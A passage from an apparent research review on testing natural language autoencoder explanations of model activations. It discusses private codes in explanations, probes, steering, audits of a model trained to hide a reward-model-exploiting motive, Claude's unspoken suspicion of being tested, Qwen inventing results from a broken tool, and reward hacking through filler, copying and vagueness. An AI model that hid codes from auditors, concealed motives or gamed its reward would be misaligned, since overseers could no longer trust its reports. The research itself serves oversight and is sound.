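Researchers have looked for codes in released NLAs mainly by paraphrasing the explanations. A code that depends on exact wording should stop working when someone else rewrites the text. The small losses that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for the Claude NLAs didn't grow during training. The Qwen2.5-7B audit gives a more detailed breakdown:

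| Change to the explanation | Share of the score that remained |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 89% |
| Replace words with synonyms | 83% |
| Mask function words such as "the" | 85% |
| Shuffle the words | 37% |
| Mask content words | 4% |

Denamganaï found a similar pattern. Shuffling the words moved the reconstruction by 15.2% of the distance to an explanation of another conversation, about seven times as far as a typical paraphrase did. He takes this to suggest that any private convention concerns word order. But shuffling also destroys ordinary meaning, so a reader relying only on ordinary English would do worse too.

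Two of his results are harder to dismiss. A paraphrase from outside the verbalizer did slightly more damage than the verbalizer's own alternative wording when both changed the same amount of text. Also, 5% of the paraphrases lost more than a quarter of the distance even though a judge considered their meaning unchanged, and reading them didn't reveal why.

Paraphrasing can disrupt a code in the wording, but it can leave a code in the false content intact. In the template stories, for example, rewriting "at the market carrying a mirror" as "with a mirror in her hands at the market" would keep both code words. The paraphrase results for the released NLAs therefore show little sign of a code in the wording, but they provide almost no evidence about whether there is one in the false content.

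Testing for the second kind requires another reconstructor. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Audrey Anurin that comes close to this test, in which a reconstructor for one model read explanations from another model's verbalizer. The explanations remained usable, but reconstruction worsened by an amount equal to roughly 20–60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. Some of that improvement may therefore depend on the particular pairing of verbalizer and reconstructor. But the two target models also differ, which could account for part of the loss.

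### Rules for a fair edit

The bakery message shows what a fair test of a single claim would involve:

1. Change the claim everywhere it appears. If the explanation gives the price three times and only one becomes £60, the reconstructor can still use the other two.
2. Change nothing else, and have a separate checker confirm both that the rest is intact and that the meaning is different. "£40" and "forty pounds" are the same claim.
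3. Check both versions against the message. Changing £40 to £60 makes a true claim false. Changing an invented Leeds to York tests only whether the reconstruction depends on the city.
4. Choose a replacement that fits the rest of the explanation. "Butcher's shop" is a poor substitute for "bakery" if the next sentence mentions a birthday cake, because the score may fall due to the contradiction.
5. Compare the fall with the effect of a harmless rewording of the same length and with the score of an explanation of an unrelated text. The unrelated text must come from another document. One control in *Train the Model, Not the Reader* initially scored above chance because it paired activations from neighbouring positions in the same document.
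6. Change specifics singly and in groups, and report the two results separately.
7. Repeat the test with a reconstructor that has never seen the verbalizer's output.

An edit that follows all these rules is still an artificial error. FEQA was very sensitive to swapped names but failed on the mistakes that a summarizer made by itself, and Denamganaï says the biggest gap in his study is that it has no test on freely generated confabulations. One remedy is to correct an error the model made, as Ramprasad and Wallace did with summaries. If the verbalizer itself writes that the cake cost £60, correcting the price to £40 should raise the score.

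## Claims about the model itself, which no source text can settle

A judge who reads the bakery message can confirm that the cake cost £40, but not that an activation encodes the customer's anger or that the model is planning to refuse. Denamganaï gives a formal reason for this that applies to any checker, whatever it reads.

Let π be one complete run of a model, including its weights, its input and every intermediate computation, and let A(π) be the set of claims that are true of that run. A checker sees only part of the run, X(π), which might be the transcript or a single activation. Many different runs could look the same to the checker, and what the checker sees settles a claim only if the claim is true of all of them:

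A_X(x) = ⋂ {A(π′) : X(π′) = x}

Here x is what the checker saw. Suppose two chat models receive the bakery message, and one would refuse while the other would write the reviews. From the message alone, a checker can verify "The text is about a bakery", which is true of both runs, but not "The model is planning to refuse", which is true of only one. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* provides a real example, in which models with different secret words received identical prompts and differed only in their weights.

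Extra evidence can only rule out possible runs, so a claim that is already settled stays settled. Adding an activation to the transcript can therefore help an auditor only on claims the transcript leaves open. A test of claims about the input can't show this advantage, because the transcript already settles them. Denamganaï acknowledges that his own comparisons of true and altered explanations have this limitation. An auditor who has only the activation could do worse than one who has only the transcript, because the activation may not have kept the £40.

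The weights and the input together determine the whole run, so by this definition they settle every claim about it, even though nobody can read a plan from billions of weights. A single activation may settle less than an auditor hopes, because information can reach the model's later output through other tokens without passing through the activation that the NLA reads. Checking a state or process claim therefore takes other evidence, which depends on the claim, and researchers have tried several kinds.

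### Testing a neuron's label literally

A neuron label is one claim about a model's internals that researchers can check directly. They can run the model on any text and record when the neuron is active. This record takes the place of the source text.

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used recorded activations to score the labels GPT-4 wrote for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. In its method, simulation scoring, GPT-4 reads a label and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

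Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested whether labels were literally true, so that "days of the week" means the neuron is active on every day of the week and on nothing else. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it and placed them in sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 decide whether the label covered that text.

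On average, a neuron was active on 64% of the phrases that fit its label (precision), and the label covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron (recall). The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. The labels were informative, but even the best-scoring ones were often wrong. For example, a neuron labeled "color-related words" was active in a sentence about a violet and pink sky, but it was not active on the word "magenta" and was active in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

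The simulation score did not reflect these errors. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1, partly because all the scores in the sample were between 0.8 and 1, which left little variation. Huang and colleagues give a more basic reason. The score used ten passages per neuron, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The five most active passages all contain "2000", so they fit the label. The error can show up only if a random passage contains "2001". If one passage in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random passages will is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The label would almost always get a perfect score, although half of what it covers is wrong.

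EleutherAI, a research group, likewise describes simulation scoring as biased toward recall. Its example is a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "stop" covers every activation of this feature, but also many uses of the word where the feature is inactive. The remedy is to choose test passages because they fit the label, as Huang and colleagues did.

An accurate label for a neuron still wouldn't show that the model uses the neuron for the labeled concept. To test this, Huang and colleagues swapped values between runs. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If the model uses a set of neurons to represent the year, copying their values from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into the first run should change the answer to 2001.

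For most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Labels about numbers did somewhat better, but still far worse than simply picking neurons whose activity correlated with the concept. These results may reflect the limits of single neurons more than flaws in the labels, because Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behavior. The results also come from GPT-2 XL, a small, old model.

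Researchers now often label features found by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead. An SAE breaks an activation down into a small number of active directions. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether descriptions of these features helped a language model predict another model's behavior, and found that they did not. The test measured usefulness and leaves open whether the descriptions were accurate, since a description can be right about when a feature is active without helping to explain why the model acted as it did.

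### Probes for content chosen in advance

An NLA explanation describes a single activation, so nobody can test it by collecting more examples of that activation. But a probe can test some of its claims about what the activation encodes. For example, a probe trained to detect the word "refund" can provide separate evidence on whether the activation encodes that word. This works only if the activation holds the information in a form that a simple classifier can detect.

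*Train the Model, Not the Reader* introduces a method called RECAP, which trains the target model to keep chosen information readable. It adds small linear classifiers, or heads, at one layer and trains them together with the model:

total loss = language-modeling loss + w × classifier loss

The weight w sets how much readability counts relative to predicting text. In the main test, continued training of the small model Pythia-160M kept a chosen list of content words readable. In one configuration with 64 words, the language-modeling loss rose by 0.010 nats, an increase indistinguishable from zero.

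Every reported result comes from new probes trained separately afterwards, an important precaution because the original training loss could be misleading. With 512 words and a poorly designed loss, the original heads learned to predict "absent" nearly every time. Most words are absent from most texts, so the training loss looked good even though the new probes found no readable information. Balancing the loss between present and absent words fixed the problem.

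A verbalizer then wrote claims about which words had occurred in the text, and a probe scored each claim. The table gives the AUROC, here the chance that a random true claim scores higher than a random false one:

| Test of the probe | RECAP model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| The verbalizer's own claims | 0.965 | 0.823 |
| False claims edited to keep the reconstruction score high | 0.952 | 0.508 |
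| False claims edited by someone who also knows the probe | 0.909 | 0.242 |
| Words that nobody had chosen in advance | 0.66 | 0.70 |

For the second row, an adversary replaced a true word in an explanation with an absent one, picking the replacement that kept the reconstruction score highest. This removed about 87% of the penalty the false word would otherwise have caused. The probe still worked on the RECAP model because it reads the activation, which editing the explanation doesn't change. But reading the activation wasn't enough by itself, because the probe on the ordinary model did no better than guessing.

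RECAP also raised the share of the verbalizer's claims that were true from 6% to 44%, and changes to the reconstructor raised it to at most 63%. A probe reached about 80% at the same recall. The probe is therefore the better tool when an auditor already knows which word to look for, and the verbalizer's explanation is mainly useful for suggesting what to look for.

RECAP's main limitation, shown in the last row of the table, is that it gives no advantage for information that nobody chose before training. It also can't be added to a frozen model, and without the heads, later fine-tuning erodes its effect within a few hundred steps. Ordinary probes also degrade with training, and ones fitted to a model that was still training fell to nearly chance within 1,500 steps. The information was still there, and a linear adjustment restored the probes, so anyone who monitors a model during training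 has to keep recalibrating them.

RECAP's use of words as targets also matters. A program can label which words a text contains, and so supply as many training examples as the heads need, but it can't label which texts make a model plan to refuse or suspect a test. RECAP therefore confirms state claims of the form "this activation records that the text contained this word", which are the state claims closest to input claims.

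Reading a concept with a probe also does not confirm that the model uses it. Replacing the activation at the chosen layer barely changed the model's behavior, with an effect of about 0.003. A model could reason about a refund in one place while storing "refund" in another, where a probe can read it.

### Steering with an edited explanation

To test whether a model uses something, researchers have to change it and see what happens. In the experiment with the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout an explanation. If Δ is the reconstruction of the edited explanation minus the reconstruction of the original, they changed the activation h to

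h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

The factor α sets the size of the change relative to the activation. The edit changed the activation at a single token, the line break after "grab it". It worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as a line ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit didn't always give the model a coherent new plan.

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the steering may have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a reward function that favored even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd one.

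Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations of the token that closed the reward function, then averaged the resulting steering vectors over five explanations. Adding this average at that token made Claude give odd numbers more often than adding a random vector did, and every answer was still a number. This change in behavior matched the edit, which changed what the text implied about the reward without naming any number that Claude could copy.

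These results are good evidence that the reconstructor can turn an English statement into a direction that affects the model in a fitting way, but weaker evidence that the original explanation was true. Adding "mouse" might change the rhyme even if Claude had no plan at that point. Huang and colleagues' swaps are less open to this problem because the inserted values came from the model's own runs.

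Two controls would be more informative than a random vector, which is a weak comparison because most random directions have little meaning in the model. The first would delete the rabbit claims without adding a mouse and check whether the model stops rhyming with "rabbit". The second would edit a claim known to be false, such as the quotation about a white jacket. If changing the jacket to a hat steers the poem equally well, then successful steering doesn't distinguish a true claim from an invented one.

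Steering can also test an explanation in the opposite direction. Bazzani and Mossing added vectors for 58 concepts to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 while it processed ordinary documents, and checked whether the explanations mentioned the added concept. They had first tested whether each vector made Qwen generate text about its concept, and dropped "xylophones" because its vector didn't.

Adding a vector for a chosen concept gives researchers a known internal state that isn't in the text. Denamganaï recommends similar experiments, because anyone who reads only the unchanged transcript would have to guess the concept. A correct explanation confirms that the verbalizer can report an added concept. But the added vector may be unusually strong or unlike anything the model produces by itself, so the verbalizer may still fail on naturally occurring thoughts.

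### Facts and behavior that researchers can check

Sometimes a researcher knows a fact that the model has probably inferred but can't state. Bazzani and Mossing used three such facts: the age group of a blog's author (901 posts), the period in which a book was written (996 excerpts) and the native language of someone writing in English (849 essays). They removed documents that revealed the answer, then asked Qwen3-8B the question in 32 wordings, giving it either the document or NLA explanations of several activations from the document.

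For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate with the explanations, which gave it something it couldn't get by reading the text itself. By contrast, Li and colleagues' text-only baseline had equalled or beaten activation readers on a different benchmark. A correct answer supports a state claim such as "the activation encodes that the author is a native Korean speaker". But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate from the text alone, so an auditor with a stronger model wouldn't need the explanations for these facts.

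Bazzani and Mossing's other tests concern processes. In one, Qwen saw 31 multiple-choice questions, with a black square marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong option in the last. If Qwen chose the marked option but answered correctly without the square, they counted the answer as influenced by the square. If it gave the same wrong answer either way, they counted it as uninfluenced. They collected 438 cases of each kind, matched for difficulty, and asked a judge to distinguish the two kinds using an explanation of the activation at the last square.

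This tests a process claim because the transcript shows a misleading mark and a wrong answer in both kinds of case. Only rerunning the question without the mark shows whether the mark changed the answer. Accuracy improved during the first 100 training iterations and then stopped improving. None of the changes Bazzani and Mossing made to the NLA raised accuracy, although those changes improved most other scores. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

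Another test gave Qwen 62 clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken. The researchers kept the cases in which it reliably invented a result without admitting it. Some explanations of the invented result contained phrases such as "mock license records", and about 1% of explanations of honest transcripts triggered a false alarm. The results varied so much between training runs that Bazzani and Mossing didn't use them to compare NLAs. A careful reader could also spot many of these inventions in the transcript, where a tool fails and Qwen gives an answer anyway. The test would be more informative if it included a comparison with a judge that read only the transcript.

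Karvonen and colleagues included that comparison, and their test covers a much wider range of behavior. They sampled 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for surprising behavior. An AI agent then varied the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained a program containing the function randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the two parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30, which showed that the original names had been causing it.

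Each test item was a claim that a certain edit to the prompt would change a certain behavior. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had changed it by no more than 15. The false claims were plausible, because the agent had thought each edit promising enough to try. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions, it could also use one of three tools up to five times:

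- an activation oracle, which answered questions about a chosen stretch of the transcript
- an NLA, which described up to 32 activations per use
- an SAE, which listed the 15 most active features, with their descriptions, at up to 32 tokens per use

None of the tools led to better predictions than reading the transcript alone, for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. Replacing Claude with GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool, but this brought no gain. The tools did affect the predictions, but the cases where they misled offset the cases where they helped.

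The content of the explanations suggests why. They nearly always mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit targeted and the behavior, but a judge found an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the true claims. In the bakery case, such an explanation would mention fake reviews and a refusal without indicating that one led to the other. An auditor can usually see both in the transcript already, but not whether they are connected.

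Karvonen and colleagues caution that the test is a stand-in for harder problems. Anyone who can run the model can make the edit and see the result, and a full investigation costs only about $1 to $2. The tools would be most valuable where no such edit exists, for example in deciding whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested changed the model's behavior. The researchers also couldn't let the tools intervene on the model, because that would have come close to running the experiment. Some outcomes may be unpredictable without an intervention, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

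The same kinds of tools have done better on models with planted secrets. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent audit the model that was trained to exploit the biases of reward models and that hid doing so. With an NLA, the agent could identify the hidden motive without seeing the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably made possible. An SAE didn't help, as it revealed individual biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but not the idea that connected them.

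Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what an auditor has to notice. A planted secret tends to stand out because it appears as a concept unrelated to the conversation. The cause of ordinary behavior is usually something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, and mentioning it doesn't distinguish it from the rest of the prompt. Success with secret-keeping models therefore supports claims that a concept is present in the activation, but doesn't show that explanations can identify causes.

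NLAs might still be useful for suggesting causes that researchers then check, as with the Russian replies. Karvonen and colleagues looked at that case and three others from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work, and found that Claude Opus could guess the cause each time from a description of the behavior alone. The NLA may have saved time by making one possibility stand out, but these cases don't show that it identified any causes a good guesser would have missed.

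Asking the model itself doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how prompt edits would change their own behavior. Each model predicted its own behavior no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so the training didn't bring out any special access the models may have to their own workings.

### Suspicion of a test, and claims that recur

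Researchers can't check some claims against a known fact or with a clean experiment. To test explanations that said Claude believed it was in a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect this belief and checked whether the explanations changed in the expected direction.

A transcript counted as showing awareness of being tested if a grader found signs of it in any of 50 explanations. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness, and on seven of those 10 Claude never wrote that it suspected a test. Of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, two counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

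The researchers then steered Claude with vectors that represented being tested. Steering toward being tested raised measured awareness on all six evaluations, and steering away lowered it. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

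These results fit the idea that the explanations track what Claude believes, but the results of two of the three comparisons could also come from the text alone. Benchmark questions look more like tests than their realistic rewrites do, so a verbalizer that only recovered the text and described its genre would mention tests more often for the original prompts, whatever Claude believed. Some of the explanations named the benchmark. Using a judge that read only the transcript would show how much of the pattern comes from the text.

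The steering result is harder to explain this way, since the evaluation prompts stayed the same. But if the verbalizer reads activations after researchers have added a "test" direction, it may only be reporting what they added. That would usefully confirm that the verbalizer can detect the idea of a test, but not that Claude represented the idea before steering. Steering can also change what Claude writes, and the verbalizer could pick up the change from Claude's response. Keeping the whole transcript fixed, as Denamganaï proposes, would rule this out.

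The percentages are also hard to interpret by themselves. Because one explanation in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per explanation would flag about 5% of transcripts (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). An awareness rate of 20% doesn't mean Claude thought there was a 20% chance of a test, or that it suspected a test in exactly a fifth of cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions.

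Repetition is another indirect sign that a claim is true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier explanations repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. This makes sense for invented details, which often change from one explanation to the next, as happened with the three different real names for Jonn Hart.

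The researchers have also used the pattern to interpret claims about the model's processing. When Claude reported 491 instead of the rigged tool's 492, references to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. They concluded that Claude had registered the discrepancy and hadn't been planning to deceive. Their reading is reasonable, but they measured the link between repetition and truth only for claims about the input.

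Repetition could be a misleading guide to whether a claim about the model is true. A verbalizer with a fixed bias, such as predicting that chat models will refuse, might repeat the same wrong claim at every token. A true claim might also appear only once. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, explanations revealed a model's secret word far more often at the start of its reply than anywhere else, so an auditor who discarded claims that didn't recur could miss it.

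### Does accuracy about the text predict accuracy about the model?

An auditor who finds that most of an explanation's quotations are invented will naturally doubt its claims about the model's plans. Denamganaï considers claims about the text the easy case, so he thinks an NLA that gets them wrong gives an auditor no reason to trust it on claims that nobody can check. But he points out that an NLA could be more accurate about plans than about quotations if the activation encodes an intention more distinctly than the details of the input.

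Some results suggest that accuracy about the text and accuracy about the model don't always go together. NLAs that misquote the text most of the time have still revealed secret words and a hidden motive. Bazzani and Mossing briefly trained an NLA to make fewer false claims about the text and its likely continuations. Its claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but it became worse at mentioning concepts that the researchers had added to the activations, and no better at recognizing when a hint had misled the model. Similarly, the explanations in Karvonen and colleagues' results usually included the right part of the prompt and the right behavior, but not the causal link between them.

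None of these results measures the relationship directly. They compare average scores from different tests, and averages can hide a relationship that appears across individual explanations. For a given NLA, an explanation that describes the text accurately may still be more likely to be right about the model too.

Models with secret words would allow a direct test, at least for state claims. Researchers could take many explanations from the same NLA, score each one's claims about the text against the transcript, and record whether it contained the secret word. If the more accurate explanations revealed the word more often, an auditor could use errors about the text as a warning sign. The cases with misleading hints would allow the same comparison for a process claim, because rerunning each question without the hint shows which explanations were right.

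## What happens when a claim check becomes a training reward

A developer can add a claim check's score to the training reward so that the verbalizer learns to write explanations that pass. This helps only if writing true explanations is the easiest way to score well. When a model raises its reward in some other way, researchers call it reward hacking. Summarizers and question-answering systems showed several forms of it before anyone put claim checks into the reward for an NLA.

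### Filler

Ramprasad and Wallace tested whether they could raise a summary's factuality score without changing its facts. They built the phrase "the document discusses" from word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary entails information in the document. Neither has any factual content, and the phrase isn't a complete sentence.

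These phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck when submitted in their place. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors did. In one extreme case, adding "The document discusses" after a claim that water has "structural memory" raised MiniCheck's score for the claim from 0.005 to 0.49. The phrases barely affected scores from GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to rate consistency.

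The phrases are unlike the text these metrics learned from, so the wrong scores are perhaps unsurprising. But reinforcement learning tries many wordings and makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so a model could arrive at phrases like these during training.

Filler can also consist of true claims. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) trains a model to write long answers with the reward

F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference model's, otherwise 0)

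where T is the number of claims and F the number that evidence supports. The second term rewards detail and the third rewards relevance and general quality. *Only Say What You Know* explains that a reward for precision needs such terms to prevent very short answers.

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five training methods, including FactGRPO, which uses this three-part reward. They found claims that were supported but irrelevant to the prompt in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Even the first term of the reward encourages padding, since an answer whose only claim is supported earns 1/2, while one with 20 supported claims out of 20 earns 20/21.

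No method significantly outperformed the untrained model on the shared tests, with two exceptions on long answers. However, Amatya and colleagues trained FactGRPO for only a tenth of the published number of steps, so they may have underestimated it.

### Copying

A summarizer can also become more faithful by copying more of the article. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, measured how much this accounts for. They sorted training examples by the share of each reference summary's words that also occur in the article, then trained a separate BART summarizer on each quarter. These four models show how faithful a summarizer becomes through copying alone. Three annotators judged each summary of 200 news items:

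| System | Words found in the article (%) | Judged faithful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3 | 71.8 |
| Second quarter | 60.6 | 79.5 |
| Third quarter | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9 | 89.2 |
| Trained on everything | 76.1 | 83.3 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 |

Loss Truncation ignores training examples that the model finds very unlikely, and DAE trains only on words that a factuality model accepts. Neither did better than copying alone, though both look like improvements on the model trained on everything. A straight line between the third and fourth quarters gives about 87.8% at Loss Truncation's level of copying and 87.5% at DAE's, and neither method beat it. DAE did beat the equivalent line on a second dataset, which contains how-to articles.

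Summaries can become more faithful without copying more from the source. Ladhak and colleagues split the training data into quarters by how much the summaries copied, and trained a model on each. They then built a selector that takes one summary from each model and chooses the least copied one that a checker accepts. Its summaries scored about 2.5 points higher on faithfulness than the trade-off line between copying and faithfulness would predict.

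### Entailment as a reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment check directly as a reward. Their summarizer wrote one-sentence summaries of XSum articles, and an NLI model estimated the probability that the article entailed each one. The reward combined the logarithm of this probability, weighted by 1 − α, with a penalty for drifting from the original summarizer, weighted by α. These are the results for the largest model, with 11 billion parameters:

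| Measure | Before | Strong penalty (α = 0.2) | Weak penalty (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed, according to the NLI model (%) | 63.9 | 83.2 | 94.7 |
| Q², a question-answering metric | 41.1 | 48.4 | 54.8 |
| Supported, according to people (%) | 27.3 | 39.0 | 56.6 |
| Captures the important content, according to people (%) | 61.6 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Words found in the article (%) | 68.9 | 72.1 | 75.0 |
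| Length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |

This is good evidence that a factuality reward can work. It doubled the share of summaries that people considered supported, and people also said more often that the summaries captured the important content. But the score used as the reward greatly overstated the result. It was 94.7%, while people considered 56.6% of the summaries supported.

People rejected 39 of 100 summaries from the weak-penalty model by majority vote. Of these, 28 were rejected because of an invented detail, usually a name, number, place or job title that the article didn't contain. The NLI model had accepted most of these 28. Training could not remove errors that the reward failed to detect, and NLAs also get these kinds of specifics wrong.

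Some of the improvement came from giving less information. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose entailment verdict changed during training with the strong penalty, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail such as a time or place. In 13, it had used a broader description, for example writing that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The smallest model, with 220 million parameters, went much further and wrote summaries half as long as the references.

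Dropping a detail may improve a one-sentence summary. In an activation explanation, the dropped detail could be the one thing an auditor needed.

### Rewarding names that appear in the text

*Anthropic's NLA(Natural Language Autoencoder) is mostly confabulated... until I fixed the reward*, by an independent researcher, added the string-match score to an NLA's reconstruction reward. This score is the share of an explanation's names and numbers that occur in the source text.

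| Training steps with the new reward | String-match score | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

Ten language model judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time. The earlier reconstruction training had more than doubled FVE, but the judges preferred the explanations produced after it to those produced before it only 54.5% of the time, which is close to chance. The new reward clearly changed something that affected the judges' preferences, without making reconstruction worse.

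The verbalizer could have raised its string-match score without getting any more names right. An explanation with eight names, one of which is in the text, scores 0.125, and deleting five of the wrong names raises that to 0.33. Going from 0.124 to 0.417 by deletion alone would mean removing about 70% of the names and numbers. The steady FVE is some evidence that this didn't happen, because replacing all the specifics in this NLA's explanations had cut its FVE by more than half. Deleting most of them would probably have lowered it too, unless other informative words took their place.

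Copying fits the steady FVE better. The verbalizer doesn't receive the text, so it can repeat only words it can recover from the activation. These often include the most recent words, which were enough for a fairly good reconstruction in Bazzani and Mossing's test. An NLA that learned to quote the end of the text could therefore match more names and still reconstruct well, but an auditor would learn only what the transcript already shows.

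The published figures aren't enough to determine how much of the gain came from copying. Counting the names in each explanation and the longest run of words it shares with its source would help. The judges' preference doesn't settle the question, because a judge who compares an explanation with the text may well prefer one that repeats the text.

The reward also penalizes correct names that the text doesn't contain, such as "rabbit" in the carrot couplet or a secret word. Enough training on this reward could strip explanations of the names most useful to an auditor.

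### Rewarding claims that a judge accepts

Bazzani and Mossing used a judge instead of a string search. They took NLAs that had finished their 500 iterations of reconstruction training and continued for 50 more with an extra reward. Claude Opus 4.8 read the source text, four sampled continuations and a group of explanations, then gave each explanation a score s from 1 to 9. The extra reward was

0.0213 × (s − 5)/4

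so a score of 9 added 0.0213 and a score of 1 subtracted the same amount. This was enough to account for about half of the variation in the total reward.

The judge's instructions were designed to counter some forms of reward hacking. They gave high credit for correct, specific claims, almost none for true but empty statements, and heavy penalties for false claims. Claims that the judge couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state, didn't affect the score.

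Accuracy about the text rose substantially, and most other tests showed no meaningful decline. But Opus also graded the accuracy test, so part of the gain may reflect what Opus in particular tends to accept.

The exception was steering sensitivity, the rate at which explanations mention a concept that the researchers have added to the activations. It fell, possibly because of the reward itself. An added concept is in the activation but not in the text, and training had just penalized the verbalizer for mentioning things outside the text and its likely continuations.

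Bazzani and Mossing first tried penalizing false claims throughout training. The explanations then contained fewer false claims, but mainly because they were vaguer. For a text about a Korean language event at Cornell, the standard NLA wrongly named UC Berkeley and Loyola Chicago. The NLA penalized throughout training described an academic event in a "likely university setting involving students or program involvement", which is safer but gives an auditor very little information.

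A simple calculation suggests why the explanations became vague even though the judge gave vague statements almost no credit. Suppose a correct name earns a points, a wrong one loses b points, and the verbalizer is right a quarter of the time, which is roughly the rate that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found for specific details. Naming something then raises the expected score only if a/4 is greater than 3b/4, so a correct name has to earn more than three times what a wrong one loses. If it earns less, the verbalizer scores better on average by leaving names out, even if a vague statement earns nothing.

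Limiting the reward to 50 iterations avoided most of this. Opus rated the vagueness of the resulting explanations at 3.6, compared with 3.2 before the extra training. The reward still encouraged hedging, but training ended before this had much effect.

### Rewarding claims that the reconstruction uses

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* describes an attempt to reward a claim if altering it noticeably worsens the reconstruction. One version sampled several explanations and kept the best, and another used reinforcement learning. Both scored explanations clause by clause and raised the score they trained on.

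A separate audit, which altered one claim at a time, found no change after training. At the middle threshold, the reconstruction depended on 2.1% of specific claims before training, 2.5% after training with the first method and 2.0% after training with the second. These differences are well within the margin of error.

The score had risen because the verbalizers merged and rearranged their sentences. Suppose an explanation contains the clauses "this is about a bakery" and "the bakery is in Leeds", and only the first affects the reconstruction. The score is 50%. If the verbalizer merges them into "this is about a Leeds bakery", the one remaining clause affects the reconstruction and the score is 100%, although "Leeds" contributes no more than before. The audit tested claims rather than clauses, so these changes didn't inflate its result.

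A real increase would not necessarily have been an improvement, either. Reconstruction also depends on the false words in a private code, so this reward could have encouraged them.

Rewarding truth directly didn't help much in the same paper. When a judge picked the most truthful of five explanations from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the share of false claims fell only from 74.7% to 68.8%. With the much smaller Pythia-160M, a truth reward did not make the verbalizer's claims more accurate. Accurate explanations were rare among the Qwen NLA's samples, so reinforcement learning would have few to reinforce.

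### A reconstruction reward that uses more of the explanation

Lek and colleagues left truth labels out of the reward altogether. Their method, Flow-NLA, changes what the reconstructor has to do. An ordinary reconstructor makes one guess at the activation, so it can't benefit from a detail that leaves the average of the possible activations unchanged, such as "horizontal" in the four-direction example. Flow-NLA gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the explanation. Each training step works like this:

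1. The verbalizer writes several explanations of an activation x, which the method has first put on a standard scale.
2. The method mixes x with random noise ε to get ax + bε, where a² + b² = 1. A large b means mostly noise.
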